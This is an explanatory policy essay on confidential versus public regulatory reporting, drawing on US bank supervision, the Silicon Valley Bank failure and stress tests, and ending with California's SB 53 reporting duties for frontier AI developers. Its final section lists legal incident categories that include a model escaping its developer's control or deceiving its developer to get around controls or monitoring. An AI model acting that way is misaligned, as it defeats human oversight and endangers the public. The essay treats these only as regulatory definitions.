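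Finally, the firm has to control the conduct that the measure reflects. The Commonwealth Fund reports that doctors' groups in Wisconsin improved on many published measures, including cholesterol control and breast cancer screening, but told researchers they could act on only some of the measures. A hospital that scores badly because its patients are poor or frail may find it easier to take different patients than to change its care.

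A risk assessment raises the opposite difficulty, because the firm controls both its conduct and how the risk is measured. If the ventilator company had to publish its estimated failure rate, it could lower the figure by replacing the seal or by assuming that hospitals keep their equipment cooler. Hospitals could not tell from the figure which it had done unless someone independent had checked the assumption.

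## How bank supervisors apply pressure in private

Bank examiners check the assumptions behind a bank's estimates of its own risk, and they seldom publish what they find. They can still make a bank change its conduct, because a poor assessment costs the bank money and restricts what it can do, even if no customer hears about it. American bank supervision is therefore the strongest example of confidential reporting that can change what firms do. But the system can break down, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 unresolved findings against it when it failed in March 2023.

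### From an examination to an order

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits. Examiners must visit each bank at least once a year, or every 18 months for some small ones. Examiners at large banks have offices in the headquarters, as Prescott and Slivinski explain in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (2009). Between examinations they meet managers and read the bank's internal risk reports. This continuing access gives them a fair chance of noticing what a bank has left out.

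Examiners sum up their judgement of a bank in a CAMELS rating. The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash when it has to) and sensitivity to market risk, such as a change in interest rates. Examiners score each of these, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). One serious weakness can lead to a poor overall score, because examiners don't average the six scores. The Federal Reserve separately rates the parent companies of the largest banks on capital, liquidity and governance. Its two failing grades are Deficient-1 and the more serious Deficient-2.

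Examiners also write up specific weaknesses as "matters requiring attention" or, if they are urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". The bank has to respond and fix them. If that isn't enough, supervisors can negotiate a memorandum of understanding, an informal and normally private agreement on what the bank will fix. The last step is a formal order, which the regulator can back with fines and generally has to publish.

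A poor rating penalizes a bank well before that last step. The FDIC charges riskier banks higher insurance premiums and uses CAMELS ratings to set them. Regulators are also less likely to approve a poorly rated bank's merger, and a parent company that no longer counts as "well managed" loses some of its freedom to buy firms or enter new businesses.

### Who may read the findings

Ratings, examination reports and related letters are confidential supervisory information. Under Federal Reserve rules described in Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*, a bank may show them to its directors, staff and parent company and, on certain conditions, to its outside accountants and lawyers. Anyone else has to apply to the Federal Reserve Board's general counsel for access, so depositors, shareholders and credit rating agencies do not normally see them.

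A bank cannot publish its rating, even a good one. According to a critic of the practice writing in Open Banker, the agencies have long treated examination reports as government property and claimed that disclosing one without permission is a felony.

### The arguments for secrecy

One argument for secrecy is that publication could start a run. Depositors with more money in a bank than the FDIC insures are better off withdrawing it before others do, so a frank report on a weak but solvent bank could destroy it. Pierre Chaigneau, quoted in Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests*, argues that regulators should withhold individual banks' results in good times, when depositors assume that most banks are healthy. In a crisis, when depositors distrust every bank, publication can help by showing which ones are sound.

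The other argument for confidentiality is that it encourages banks to be candid. A court quoted in Brookings' *The Curse of Confidential Supervisory Information* described supervision as a continuing exchange that depends on the quality of communication between bank and regulator. Edward Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, made the argument in economic terms in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008). A bank that admits a problem to its examiner already faces the examiner's response. If the examiner publishes the finding, the bank also faces the market's response, so it has more reason to keep quiet. Healthy banks have nothing to lose by publication, so supervisors would lose information mainly from the troubled banks they most need to hear from.

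Suppose a bank discovers a batch of bad loans. If it tells the examiners, they will make it raise capital, which will cost it 10. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that they will find the loans anyway, in which case they will impose costs of 60. Silence has an expected cost of 12, so the bank tells them. Now suppose the agency publishes its findings, and the market's reaction costs the bank another 15. Telling the examiners now costs 25, while silence has an expected cost of 15 (20% of 75), so the bank says nothing.

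Prescott also concluded that regulators must stop banks from publishing their own ratings, because once the best banks published theirs, the rest would have to do the same. Unlike the surgeons who had never heard of the hidden stapler reports, investors know that every bank has a rating, so they would notice if one withheld it.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024) objects that Prescott's analysis leaves out any benefit from publication, and proposes punishing banks more heavily for misleading examiners. In the example, the bank would be candid again if the penalty for concealment rose from 60 to more than 110, or if the examiners' chance of finding the loans rose above one in three. The latter is an argument for more examiners rather than more secrecy. Prescott and Slivinski acknowledge that publication might make supervisors act sooner.

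Banks also have reasons to hide things from examiners, so even confidential supervision does not guarantee candour. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) is a theoretical study of a bank that chooses which of its risk models to show a regulator, who can look for the others. It finds that closer monitoring leads the bank to produce less information in the first place, which is a concern for any regulator that relies on a firm's own risk assessments.

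### Evidence that supervision reduces risk

The effects of bank supervision are hard to measure because examiners spend more time on banks that already look risky. To address this, *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the few largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more of the supervisors' time, with similar banks that are not among the largest in their own districts. The more closely supervised banks made safer loans and had steadier results, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

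In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), Kandrac and Schlusche studied what happened after the regulator of savings and loan associations, which mostly made home loans, moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Many examiners left rather than move. The associations they had supervised then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. Regulators did not yet have to publish their formal orders, so the pressure those examiners had applied was largely private.

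Bisetti (2023) used another regulatory threshold, the size below which a bank's parent company is exempt from most reporting to the Federal Reserve. He examined how monitoring affects a bank's value rather than its risks, and his results suggest that regulators save shareholders some of the cost of watching managers.

These studies compare more supervision with less. They support the claim that supervisors can restrain banks without publicity, but do not show whether supervisors would learn less or achieve more if they published their findings.

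### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. Its parent tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these clients deposited the money they had raised, and the bank put much of it into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, and clients began withdrawing cash.

Seven weeks after the bank failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision, along with documents it normally keeps secret. Staff who had not supervised the bank wrote the review and cautioned that they had worked quickly and with hindsight.

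| Date | What supervisors did | What was happening at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated management and the bank overall 2, and liquidity 1 | Deposits were pouring in |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, two of them urgent | Its parent's share price reached its peak |
| May 2022 | Issued urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | The chief risk officer had left in April |
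| August 2022 | Lowered management and the overall rating to 3, and liquidity to 2 | It was failing its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding that its interest-rate models were unreliable | Its managers now expected income from interest to fall |
| December 2022 | Warned senior officials that liquidity was its greatest exposure in a recession | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year |
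| March 2023 | Were still drafting a memorandum of understanding | It failed on 10 March |

The bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar firms, and 12 of them were urgent. The oldest finding dated from June 2019. But the total is a poor guide to how well examiners had understood the danger. By a count of the Federal Reserve's list, 13 of the findings concerned computer systems and data security, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest rates. Examiners opened that one less than four months before the bank failed, although the bank had breached its own long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017.

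Managers at Silicon Valley Bank sometimes dealt with a bad result by changing how they calculated it. In April 2022 they assumed that deposits would stay longer, which made the interest-rate risk look smaller without reducing it. In August the bank's own test showed that it would run about $18 billion short in a month of heavy withdrawals. In October managers changed two assumptions, which together cut the cash the test required by about $13 billion. Examiners knew about the October changes and planned to assess them in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

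Bank examiners therefore had something that the FAA lacked with Boeing: they could see the assumptions. They were slow to use what they saw.

### Why supervisors did not act sooner

A new, larger team took over the bank's supervision in 2021 and by that autumn was considering a Deficient-1 rating for governance. But the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, and officials decided they needed more evidence to reverse that judgement. Federal Reserve Board staff let them postpone the ratings until August 2022.

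Under the rules at the time, a Deficient-1 rating created a presumption that supervisors would take at least informal action. They began preparing a memorandum of understanding, which had to pass through several offices and a state regulator. They had worked on it for more than seven months when the bank failed, and still had not delivered it.

The Federal Reserve's review attributes part of the delay to a change in attitude after 2018. Supervisors told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 they warned the bank to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Between 2017 and 2020 the hours they scheduled for supervising the bank fell by more than 40%, partly because of the pandemic.

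The supervisors could have taken stronger action, such as demanding limits on the bank's risk-taking while it fixed its governance. The shortfall in its own withdrawal test apparently broke a Federal Reserve rule, so they could have ordered it to raise cash at once. Instead, they accepted managers' description of the one-month shortfall as "operational". They also chose not to cite the bank for going about eight months without a chief risk officer, because it was looking for one.

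In a letter introducing the review, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers and board first, but also said that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the public report that the law requires after a costly failure, also faulted managers for pursuing growth without adequate controls.

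### What depositors could see

Much of the evidence of danger was public. Regulatory filings showed that 94% of deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, compared with 41% at other large banks. Financial statements disclosed the unrealised losses on the bonds. Some investors had noticed, and bets against the parent company's shares began to rise in April 2022.

Most professionals were less worried. On 1 March 2023, 12 analysts recommended buying Silicon Valley Bank's stock, 11 recommended holding it and one recommended selling. Moody's had not changed its rating since 2007, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*.

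On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion the day after. The actual and expected withdrawals together came to roughly 85% of its deposits.

Depositors could not see the 31 findings, the ratings or the results of the withdrawal tests. With that information, they would have known that examiners doubted whether the managers could handle the risks, which is harder to learn from a balance sheet.

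### Whether publication would have disciplined the bank

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) argues that if outsiders had known more about the bank's position earlier, they might have warned of problems that regulators were missing. The effect would have depended heavily on what supervisors published and when.

Publishing the ratings in May 2021 would probably have done harm. Examiners had just given the bank the highest possible score for liquidity, which might have encouraged depositors to leave more money there.

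Publishing the six liquidity findings of November 2021 would have been far more useful. Interest rates were still very low, so the bank could have sold bonds without large losses and repaid cautious customers as they withdrew their deposits. Its share price was at its peak, which would have made raising capital easier. Investors might have ignored the findings, as most of them later ignored the unrealised losses, but if they had reacted, the bank would have had time to respond.

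By August 2022, publishing the bank's downgrade would have been dangerous. The bank had large unrealised losses and a shortfall in its own test, and its customers talked to one another, so news of the downgrade might well have set off the run seven months early. But the supervisors spent those months mostly preparing documents, which weakens the case for secrecy.

Publication might also have influenced the Federal Reserve rather than depositors. An official who knows the public will see that a finding from 2019 is still open in 2022 has a reason to close it or take stronger action. The ABA Banking Journal reported that Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the FDIC, suggested that regulators consider making large banks disclose important findings, with explanations from their managers.

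Publishing a full list of findings would carry other risks. Thirteen of the findings about Silicon Valley Bank concerned its computer systems and data, and some could have helped a hacker. According to American Banker's *Regulators answered half of banks’ data-security asks*, the records banks least want to lose control of include network diagrams, security test results and succession plans.

### New rules on supervision and secrecy

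Since 2025, American regulators have narrowed what examiners pursue. In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed to reserve formal findings mainly for violations of law and problems that could cause a bank material financial harm. The following month, the Federal Reserve decided that a large parent company with a single Deficient-1 rating could still count as well managed. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had only one such rating in August 2022, so it would have kept its well-managed status under the new rule.

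Supporters of the Federal Reserve's change say that examiners had spent too much time on procedures and too little on financial danger. The long list of findings about Silicon Valley Bank's computer systems gives them some support. The case also helps critics of the change, such as Barr, because examiners criticised the bank's board and risk management almost six months before they issued a finding on interest rates.

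The secrecy rules may also loosen. The FDIC generally requires banks to get approval before sharing confidential information, but in June 2026 it proposed wider exceptions (Orrick, *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval*, 2026). The OCC issued its own proposal on 3 August. Both proposals would generally let banks share findings with affiliates, contractors and merger partners without seeking approval each time (Simpson Thacher, *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information*, 2026). The OCC would also remove references to criminal penalties from its rule and let trade associations receive anonymised findings (Sidley, *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*).

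Most of this would help banks do business rather than inform depositors. But the OCC's proposal would also let banks publish some supervisory information, under certain conditions, without first notifying the agency, and would end the heightened protection after 25 years, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). If those conditions allowed a bank to publish a good rating, then by Prescott's argument other banks would soon have to publish theirs.

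The OCC says its proposal balances the trust between banks and examiners against public confidence and the openness needed to hold the agency accountable. The Brookings critic argues that the existing system has almost no accountability. Giving banks a right to disclose findings would only partly fix this, because a bank has little reason to publish a bad finding and the public would still depend on the agency to release it. The proposals would also not have covered Silicon Valley Bank, whose main federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve.

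### Why private pressure depends on escalation

Examiners' private criticism works when a bank expects worse consequences if it does nothing. Examiners' access to the bank lets them find problems, and a poor rating based on their judgment raises the bank's costs. The threat of a formal order gives managers a reason to act before those costs mount. This pressure can work without publicity, but only if the supervisor is willing to escalate.

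Supervisors lowered Silicon Valley Bank's overall rating only in August 2022, after its rapid growth had ended, so any limits on expansion could do little. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank's directors often treated findings as a compliance exercise. For years they had no reason to treat them otherwise, because the bank had a satisfactory rating and rising profits while the findings accumulated.

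Congress had tried to prevent this kind of delay with a 1991 law that requires supervisors to take certain steps when a bank's capital falls below set levels. But the rules let Silicon Valley Bank leave unrealised losses out when calculating its capital. At the end of 2022 its parent reported a main capital ratio of 12%, above the 10% average for other large banks, so the law did not require supervisors to act.

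## What changed when bank enforcement and stress tests became public

American regulators gained the power to issue formal orders against troubled banks in 1966, and they generally kept those orders secret until 1989, when Congress made them publish the orders. In 2009 the Federal Reserve and other agencies began publishing estimates of how much each of the largest banks would lose in a severe recession. Both changes let outsiders judge the regulators' work, so they offer evidence on whether regulators behave differently when the public can see what they do.

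### The end of secret orders

The FDIC proposed publishing its enforcement orders in 1985, a year after the failure of Continental Illinois, a large bank, cost it $1.1 billion. It hoped that depositors would help discipline risky banks. Banks predicted that publication would cause runs, and only 57 of the 768 letters the FDIC received supported the idea, according to *Regulators’ Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019). The proposal stalled until the savings and loan crisis, when Congress required publication in a 1989 law known as FIRREA. Regulators must now publish every final order and any notice that changes or ends one.

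The notices that end orders also reveal some of the older, secret ones. For example, a notice published in 1990 might show that a regulator had issued an order against a bank in 1987. Kleymenova and Tomy used these notices to reconstruct how regulators had behaved in secret, and published the finished study as *Observing Enforcement* (2022). According to Chicago Booth, for a 2020 draft they also collected some orders from 1983 and 1984 by hand from the National Archives, and compared the secret orders with public ones from 1989 to 1997. In the 2019 draft, they counted only the most severe kinds, such as cease-and-desist orders, which require a bank to stop an unsafe practice or a breach of the law.

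### How regulators behaved in public

Regulators issued more orders after the law took effect, and issued them sooner. The 2019 draft estimated that a bank was five times as likely to receive an order as when orders were secret.

Regulators also relied more on figures that outsiders could check. Before the law, a bank with more capital than three-quarters of its peers was about as likely to receive an order as a bank with less capital than three-quarters of them. Afterwards, the bank with more capital was 0.55 times as likely to receive one. The share of bad loans also mattered more. In the 2020 draft, when orders were secret, a bank with a high share was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as a bank with a low share. Once orders were public, it was 1.75 times as likely.

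An official defending an order can cite a published capital ratio more easily than an examiner's doubts about the managers. That may make regulators more consistent, but it may also lead them to neglect problems that only an examiner can see. Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio was above average shortly before it failed.

Enforcement orders became harder to read once they were public. According to Chicago Booth, they grew 46% longer, contained more boilerplate and required 5.5 more years of education to understand. Regulators seem to have started writing more defensively, although the usual worry is that publicity will make firms less candid.

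Local news coverage provides some of the best evidence that publicity caused these changes. In counties with more newspapers per person, regulators became 40% more likely to issue orders than when orders were secret, and they intervened 31% faster. The same law applied in every county, so its other provisions cannot easily explain why regulators changed more where more people were likely to read about their actions.

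### What happened to the banks

When enforcement orders became public, depositors withdrew money from the banks involved but did not lose faith in banks generally. The 2019 draft estimates that total deposits at these banks fell by between 3.2% and 7% compared with banks whose orders had stayed secret. Uninsured deposits fell sharply, and deposits fell further when the press covered the order. Kleymenova and Tomy found in *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility* that most of the money went to other banks in the same county or the surrounding ones, and that it came back after the order ended.

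*Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2017) reports similar behaviour in the daily account balances of one bank that failed after the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Uninsured depositors withdrew their money after bad regulatory news, though government guarantees reduced the outflow. The bank also raised its interest rates and attracted new deposits just below the insurance limit. These new depositors had little reason to care about the bank's condition, so their money weakened any pressure the withdrawals had put on the bank.

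Banks under public orders improved their capital ratios and the quality of their loans. But Chicago Booth reports that they were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks under secret orders, and that those that failed did so nearly nine months earlier.

Whether this was harmful depends on which banks failed, and the estimates do not separate banks that were already beyond saving from those that could have recovered. Closing a bank that is beyond saving nine months earlier stops it from making more bad loans and may save the insurance fund money. But publicity may also have driven away depositors and destroyed banks that could have recovered.

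### What the 1989 comparison can show

The savings and loan crisis was under way when the law took effect, and a wave of failing banks would have produced more orders even if the orders had stayed confidential. In the 2021 version of *Observing Enforcement*, Kleymenova and Tomy report that their results held when they tested this explanation and another, competition from savings and loan associations. But the same law also gave regulators stronger enforcement powers, which could have encouraged them to issue more orders. The comparison of counties helps address this problem, although counties with many newspapers may differ from others in ways that also affect their banks.

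The method also misses any secret order that ended before August 1989, because regulators never published a notice about it. Kleymenova and Tomy reduced this problem in the 2019 draft by going back only four years, since orders usually take two to four years to resolve. Some orders would still be missing, which exaggerates the increase after 1989. A bank that received an order in 1986 and failed in 1987 would also have left no published notice. Leaving out such banks understates how often banks failed after secret orders, so the findings on failure deserve less confidence than those on newspapers.

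Making enforcement public does not guarantee that it stays high. The three federal agencies averaged 341 public enforcement actions a year from 2017 to 2019 and 263 from 2023 to 2025, according to Banking Dive. The Federal Reserve's average fell from 81 to 42. Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining?* cautions that the count also depends on how often banks break the rules. Still, outsiders could see the decline and ask about it, which they could not do with private findings.

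Publishing orders also has no effect if the regulator never issues any. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were still drafting a private memorandum when the bank failed, so there was no order to disclose to depositors under the 1989 law.

### The stress test of 2009

When a regulator publishes an enforcement order, the public learns of a serious problem that the regulator has already found. A stress test is closer to a risk assessment, because it estimates what would happen to a bank in a hypothetical recession. Supervisors start with a scenario, such as a rise in unemployment and a fall in house prices, and use models to estimate the bank's losses on each kind of loan and its earnings. From these estimates they calculate how much capital the bank would have left.

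In early 2009 investors could not tell which American banks were solvent. Regulators tested the 19 largest and published the results on 7 May, including each bank's estimated losses by type of loan and the capital it needed to raise. Ten banks needed a total of about $75 billion, of which Bank of America needed almost $34 billion.

Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014) studied share prices and found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short in the stress test, but not by how much. Shares did worse at banks whose shortfalls were larger than investors had expected, so the test gave investors new information.

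It is harder to say how much the published results calmed the panic, because the government had also promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) suggests that the results were probably published mainly to convince investors that this promise was credible.

Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks’ Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, give much of the credit to the supervisors' announcing in advance what a bank needed to pass, what it would have to do if it failed, and what the supervisors would do about it. Outsiders could then hold the supervisors to those commitments. European regulators published their own tests in 2010, but Goldstein and Sapra say those tests lacked credibility and did little for the regulators' reputation.

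The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made stress tests annual and required the Federal Reserve to publish the results. The 2026 scenario had unemployment rising to 10%, house prices falling by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. The Federal Reserve applied this scenario to 32 banks (Federal Reserve, 2026).

### How publication can destroy insurance

Banks often protect themselves by sharing risk, for example by lending to one another when one runs short of cash. This works best before anyone knows which bank will need help. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that publishing such information early can leave everyone worse off, because nobody will insure a loss that is already known.

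Goldstein and Leitner apply this idea to stress tests. Suppose three banks each need assets worth $100 billion to avoid a run, and a run would cost a bank another $20 billion. The regulator finds their assets are worth $130 billion, $110 billion and $90 billion, but nobody else, including the banks, knows which bank is which. Investors will pay the average, $110 billion, for any bank's assets. If all three banks sell at that price, or agree to share their losses, none suffers a run. If the regulator publishes the results, investors will pay only $90 billion for the weakest bank's assets, and it suffers a run that secrecy would have prevented.

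In a crisis the three banks' assets might be worth only $110 billion, $90 billion and $70 billion. The average is now $90 billion, so sharing among all three cannot save them. Without sharing, the two weaker banks suffer runs, and publishing every result does not help either of them. But the regulator could announce only that the first two banks have passed and the third has failed. The two that passed average exactly $100 billion, so they can share their risk, and only the third bank suffers a run.

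| What the regulator publishes | Banks that suffer a run in normal times | Banks that suffer a run in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Only who passed, with the two strongest banks passing | 1 | 1 |
| Every result | 1 | 2 |

A regulator would find it hard to publish results only in bad times, because investors would take a sudden decision to publish as a sign of trouble. The Federal Reserve also has to publish every year.

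The argument for secrecy is weaker if banks know their own condition. The strongest bank in the first example might face a one-in-ten chance of an unexpected loss large enough to cause a run. Avoiding a 10% chance of losing $20 billion is worth $2 billion to it, so it would not accept $110 billion for assets it knows are worth $130 billion. Once it drops out, the average asset value falls, and the arrangement may collapse even if the regulator publishes nothing. Goldstein and Leitner find that in such cases the regulator may have to disclose something even in normal times to persuade strong banks to take part.

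Their basic model also treats each bank's condition as fixed. A bank that expects the regulator to publish its weaknesses may make safer loans, and the example does not include that benefit.

Goldstein and Sapra add that published results may give traders less reason to investigate banks themselves. Share prices could then become less useful to supervisors, who watch them for signs of trouble. But published results also make trading less risky, which may encourage some traders to investigate more. Goldstein and Sapra recommend publishing results for the banking system as a whole in many cases, but accept that this may put too little pressure on individual banks. Investors in 2009 could not have learned from totals alone how much capital Bank of America needed.

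### Publishing the test itself

Hintze (2026) reports in *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'* that large banks had long wanted to see the models behind their stress-test results. The results help set how much capital each bank must hold, so a model error can cost a bank a great deal of money.

On 24 October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed, in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), to publish its stress test models and let the public comment on them. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, the documents would include the models' equations, variables and assumptions, and the reasons for them. The Federal Reserve would also invite comment on the scenarios each year, and on any important change to the models before using it. Michelle Bowman,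 its vice chair for supervision, supported the proposals but complained that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

The Federal Reserve also released a draft of the 2026 scenarios that day. The final version, issued on 4 February 2026, was much the same. The Board kept existing capital requirements in place until 2027 so that it could first correct any faults people found in the models. On 30 September 2026 it adopted the reforms by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will seek comment on the models and scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years. Averaging makes capital requirements steadier, but a sudden bad result counts for only half at first.

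### Banks that fit themselves to the test

The main objection is that a bank can use its knowledge of the test to improve its result without becoming safer. Suppose the published model assumes that a severe recession would wipe out 8% of the value of office mortgages but only 4% of the value of loans to funds that own offices, when both would actually lose 8%. A bank with $100 billion in office mortgages has an estimated loss of $8 billion. If it moves half of that $100 billion into loans to the funds, the estimate falls to $6 billion, although a real recession would still cost it $8 billion. The bank may be able to hold $2 billion less capital against the same risk.

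If every bank does the same thing, one mistake in the regulator's model puts the whole banking system at risk. Goldstein and Sapra also worry that banks will copy the model instead of developing their own, and then probably nobody would notice what it leaves out. They advise regulators not to give banks the full model.

Leitner and Williams show in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that secrecy can also discourage loans that would benefit society, because a bank may avoid a loan if it cannot predict how the regulator will treat it. The regulator can reduce this problem by making the test easier, but they find that some disclosure may still be better, for instance when capital shortfalls would not do much harm.

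Public comment may catch errors like the 4% estimate before banks can exploit them. But banks will probably object only to assumptions that are too harsh, because they benefit from lenient ones. Corrections could therefore gradually make the test easier unless academics or other outsiders examine the models as closely as the banks do.

If the Federal Reserve publishes the stress test scenario before the date on which it measures a bank's holdings, the bank can rearrange them for that date and change them back afterwards. Measuring holdings before publishing the scenario would prevent this, but a bank that knows the models could still choose its loans to suit them.

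### Tests, results and responses

A regulator can publish its test, a firm's result or its own response without publishing the other two. Each choice exposes different people to criticism.

| What the regulator publishes | Banking example | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test | Stress-test models and scenarios | Outsiders can find mistakes in it | Firms fit themselves to it |
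| The result | Each bank's estimated losses | Investors can tell strong banks from weak ones | Runs and lost insurance |
| The response | Enforcement orders | The public can see whether the regulator acted | Officials write defensively and favour public signals |

When a bad result is unavoidable, Goldstein and Sapra advise publishing it with a credible plan for fixing the problem. Depositors who learn that a bank is short of capital but will receive more next month have less reason to withdraw their money than those who learn only about the shortage. This advice assumes that the regulator has a plan. If it doesn't, publication will expose the regulator's inaction as well as the bank's weakness, and that prospect gives officials a reason to prepare a plan sooner.

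### Which effects depend on bank runs

Depositors may withdraw their money from even a sound bank because they expect others to do so. But when a hospital reads about a bad seal in its ventilators, they don't become less reliable because another hospital has stopped buying them. The fear of runs is therefore a poor reason for secrecy in most other industries, though it may apply to a company that relies on short-term loans or one whose bankruptcy would leave customers without spare parts.

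Publishing risk information can cause a firm to lose its insurance even without a run. Several ventilator makers might pay the same price for liability insurance because insurers cannot tell whose seals harden in heat. If a regulator publishes that information, the maker with the worst seals will have to pay more or go without cover. That hurts the maker but gives it a reason to replace the seals, so losing cheap insurance may make patients safer.

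Firms in any industry can fit their products to a known test. Volkswagen installed software that recognised official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests. A regulator can make this harder by publishing the standard a product must meet but varying the test conditions, or by checking products in ordinary use.

Officials in other agencies may change their behaviour as bank regulators did after 1989. They may act sooner if the press can ask what they did, and they may choose the evidence that is easiest to defend in public. But neither reform tested Prescott's prediction that troubled banks would tell examiners less if the findings were public. Kleymenova and Tomy measured enforcement orders, deposits and failures, not what banks told their examiners. Examiners could also inspect the loan files themselves.

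## What AI developers must file in private and what they must publish

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, requires AI developers to file confidential risk reports with state officials. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Unlike bank examiners, the officials have no right to inspect the records behind these reports, so they depend on what the law requires developers to write down. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The European Union and China have different rules about which information is public and which is private.

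SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. Damage spread across many small incidents falls outside the definition, even if it totals more than $1 billion.

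A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

### Four streams of information in California

Large frontier developers must publish two kinds of document and send two others to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), California's disaster agency.

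| | Safety framework | Release report | Internal-use summary | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies it | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Trigger | Being a large frontier developer | Releasing a new or substantially modified model | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Discovering a critical safety incident |
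| Content | How the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk | Basic facts about the model; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and the results | A summary of the assessment | The date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use |
| Deadline | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | At or before release | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | 15 days |
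| Reader | The public | The public | Cal OES staff with a need to know | Cal OES |
| Public records law | Already public | Already public | Exempt | Exempt |
| Onward sharing | Not needed | Not needed | No provision | Legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies |
| Annual anonymised report | No | No | No | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |

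The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the capabilities the company would treat as dangerous, its use of outside assessors, its protection of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and its handling of risks from internal use. SB 53 doesn't set a safety standard for any of them, but a company has to follow the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. The risk of a fine gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

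A company must publish the release report when it makes a model available to outsiders, unless those outsiders are mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. A model used only by the company's own staff does not require one. The company may redact both published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

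The public can therefore read how a developer plans to assess the risks of using its own models, but not the findings, which go into the internal-use summary. SB 53 does not specify how long a summary should be or which tests it should mention, and it requires a summary only of assessments the company has made. A company that stopped making them might breach its own framework, but it writes that framework and can decide how often and how thoroughly to assess the risks.

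SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The ban is not limited to published statements, so it appears to cover the confidential summaries. A developer would be taking a legal risk if it reported that its model had passed a test it had failed, but would be much harder to prosecute if it wrote only that it had "identified areas for further work."

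### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

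Only the last of these covers a near miss. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to tell Cal OES. An equivalent rule would exclude most of the pilots' reports that NASA collects, because they describe mistakes that injured nobody.

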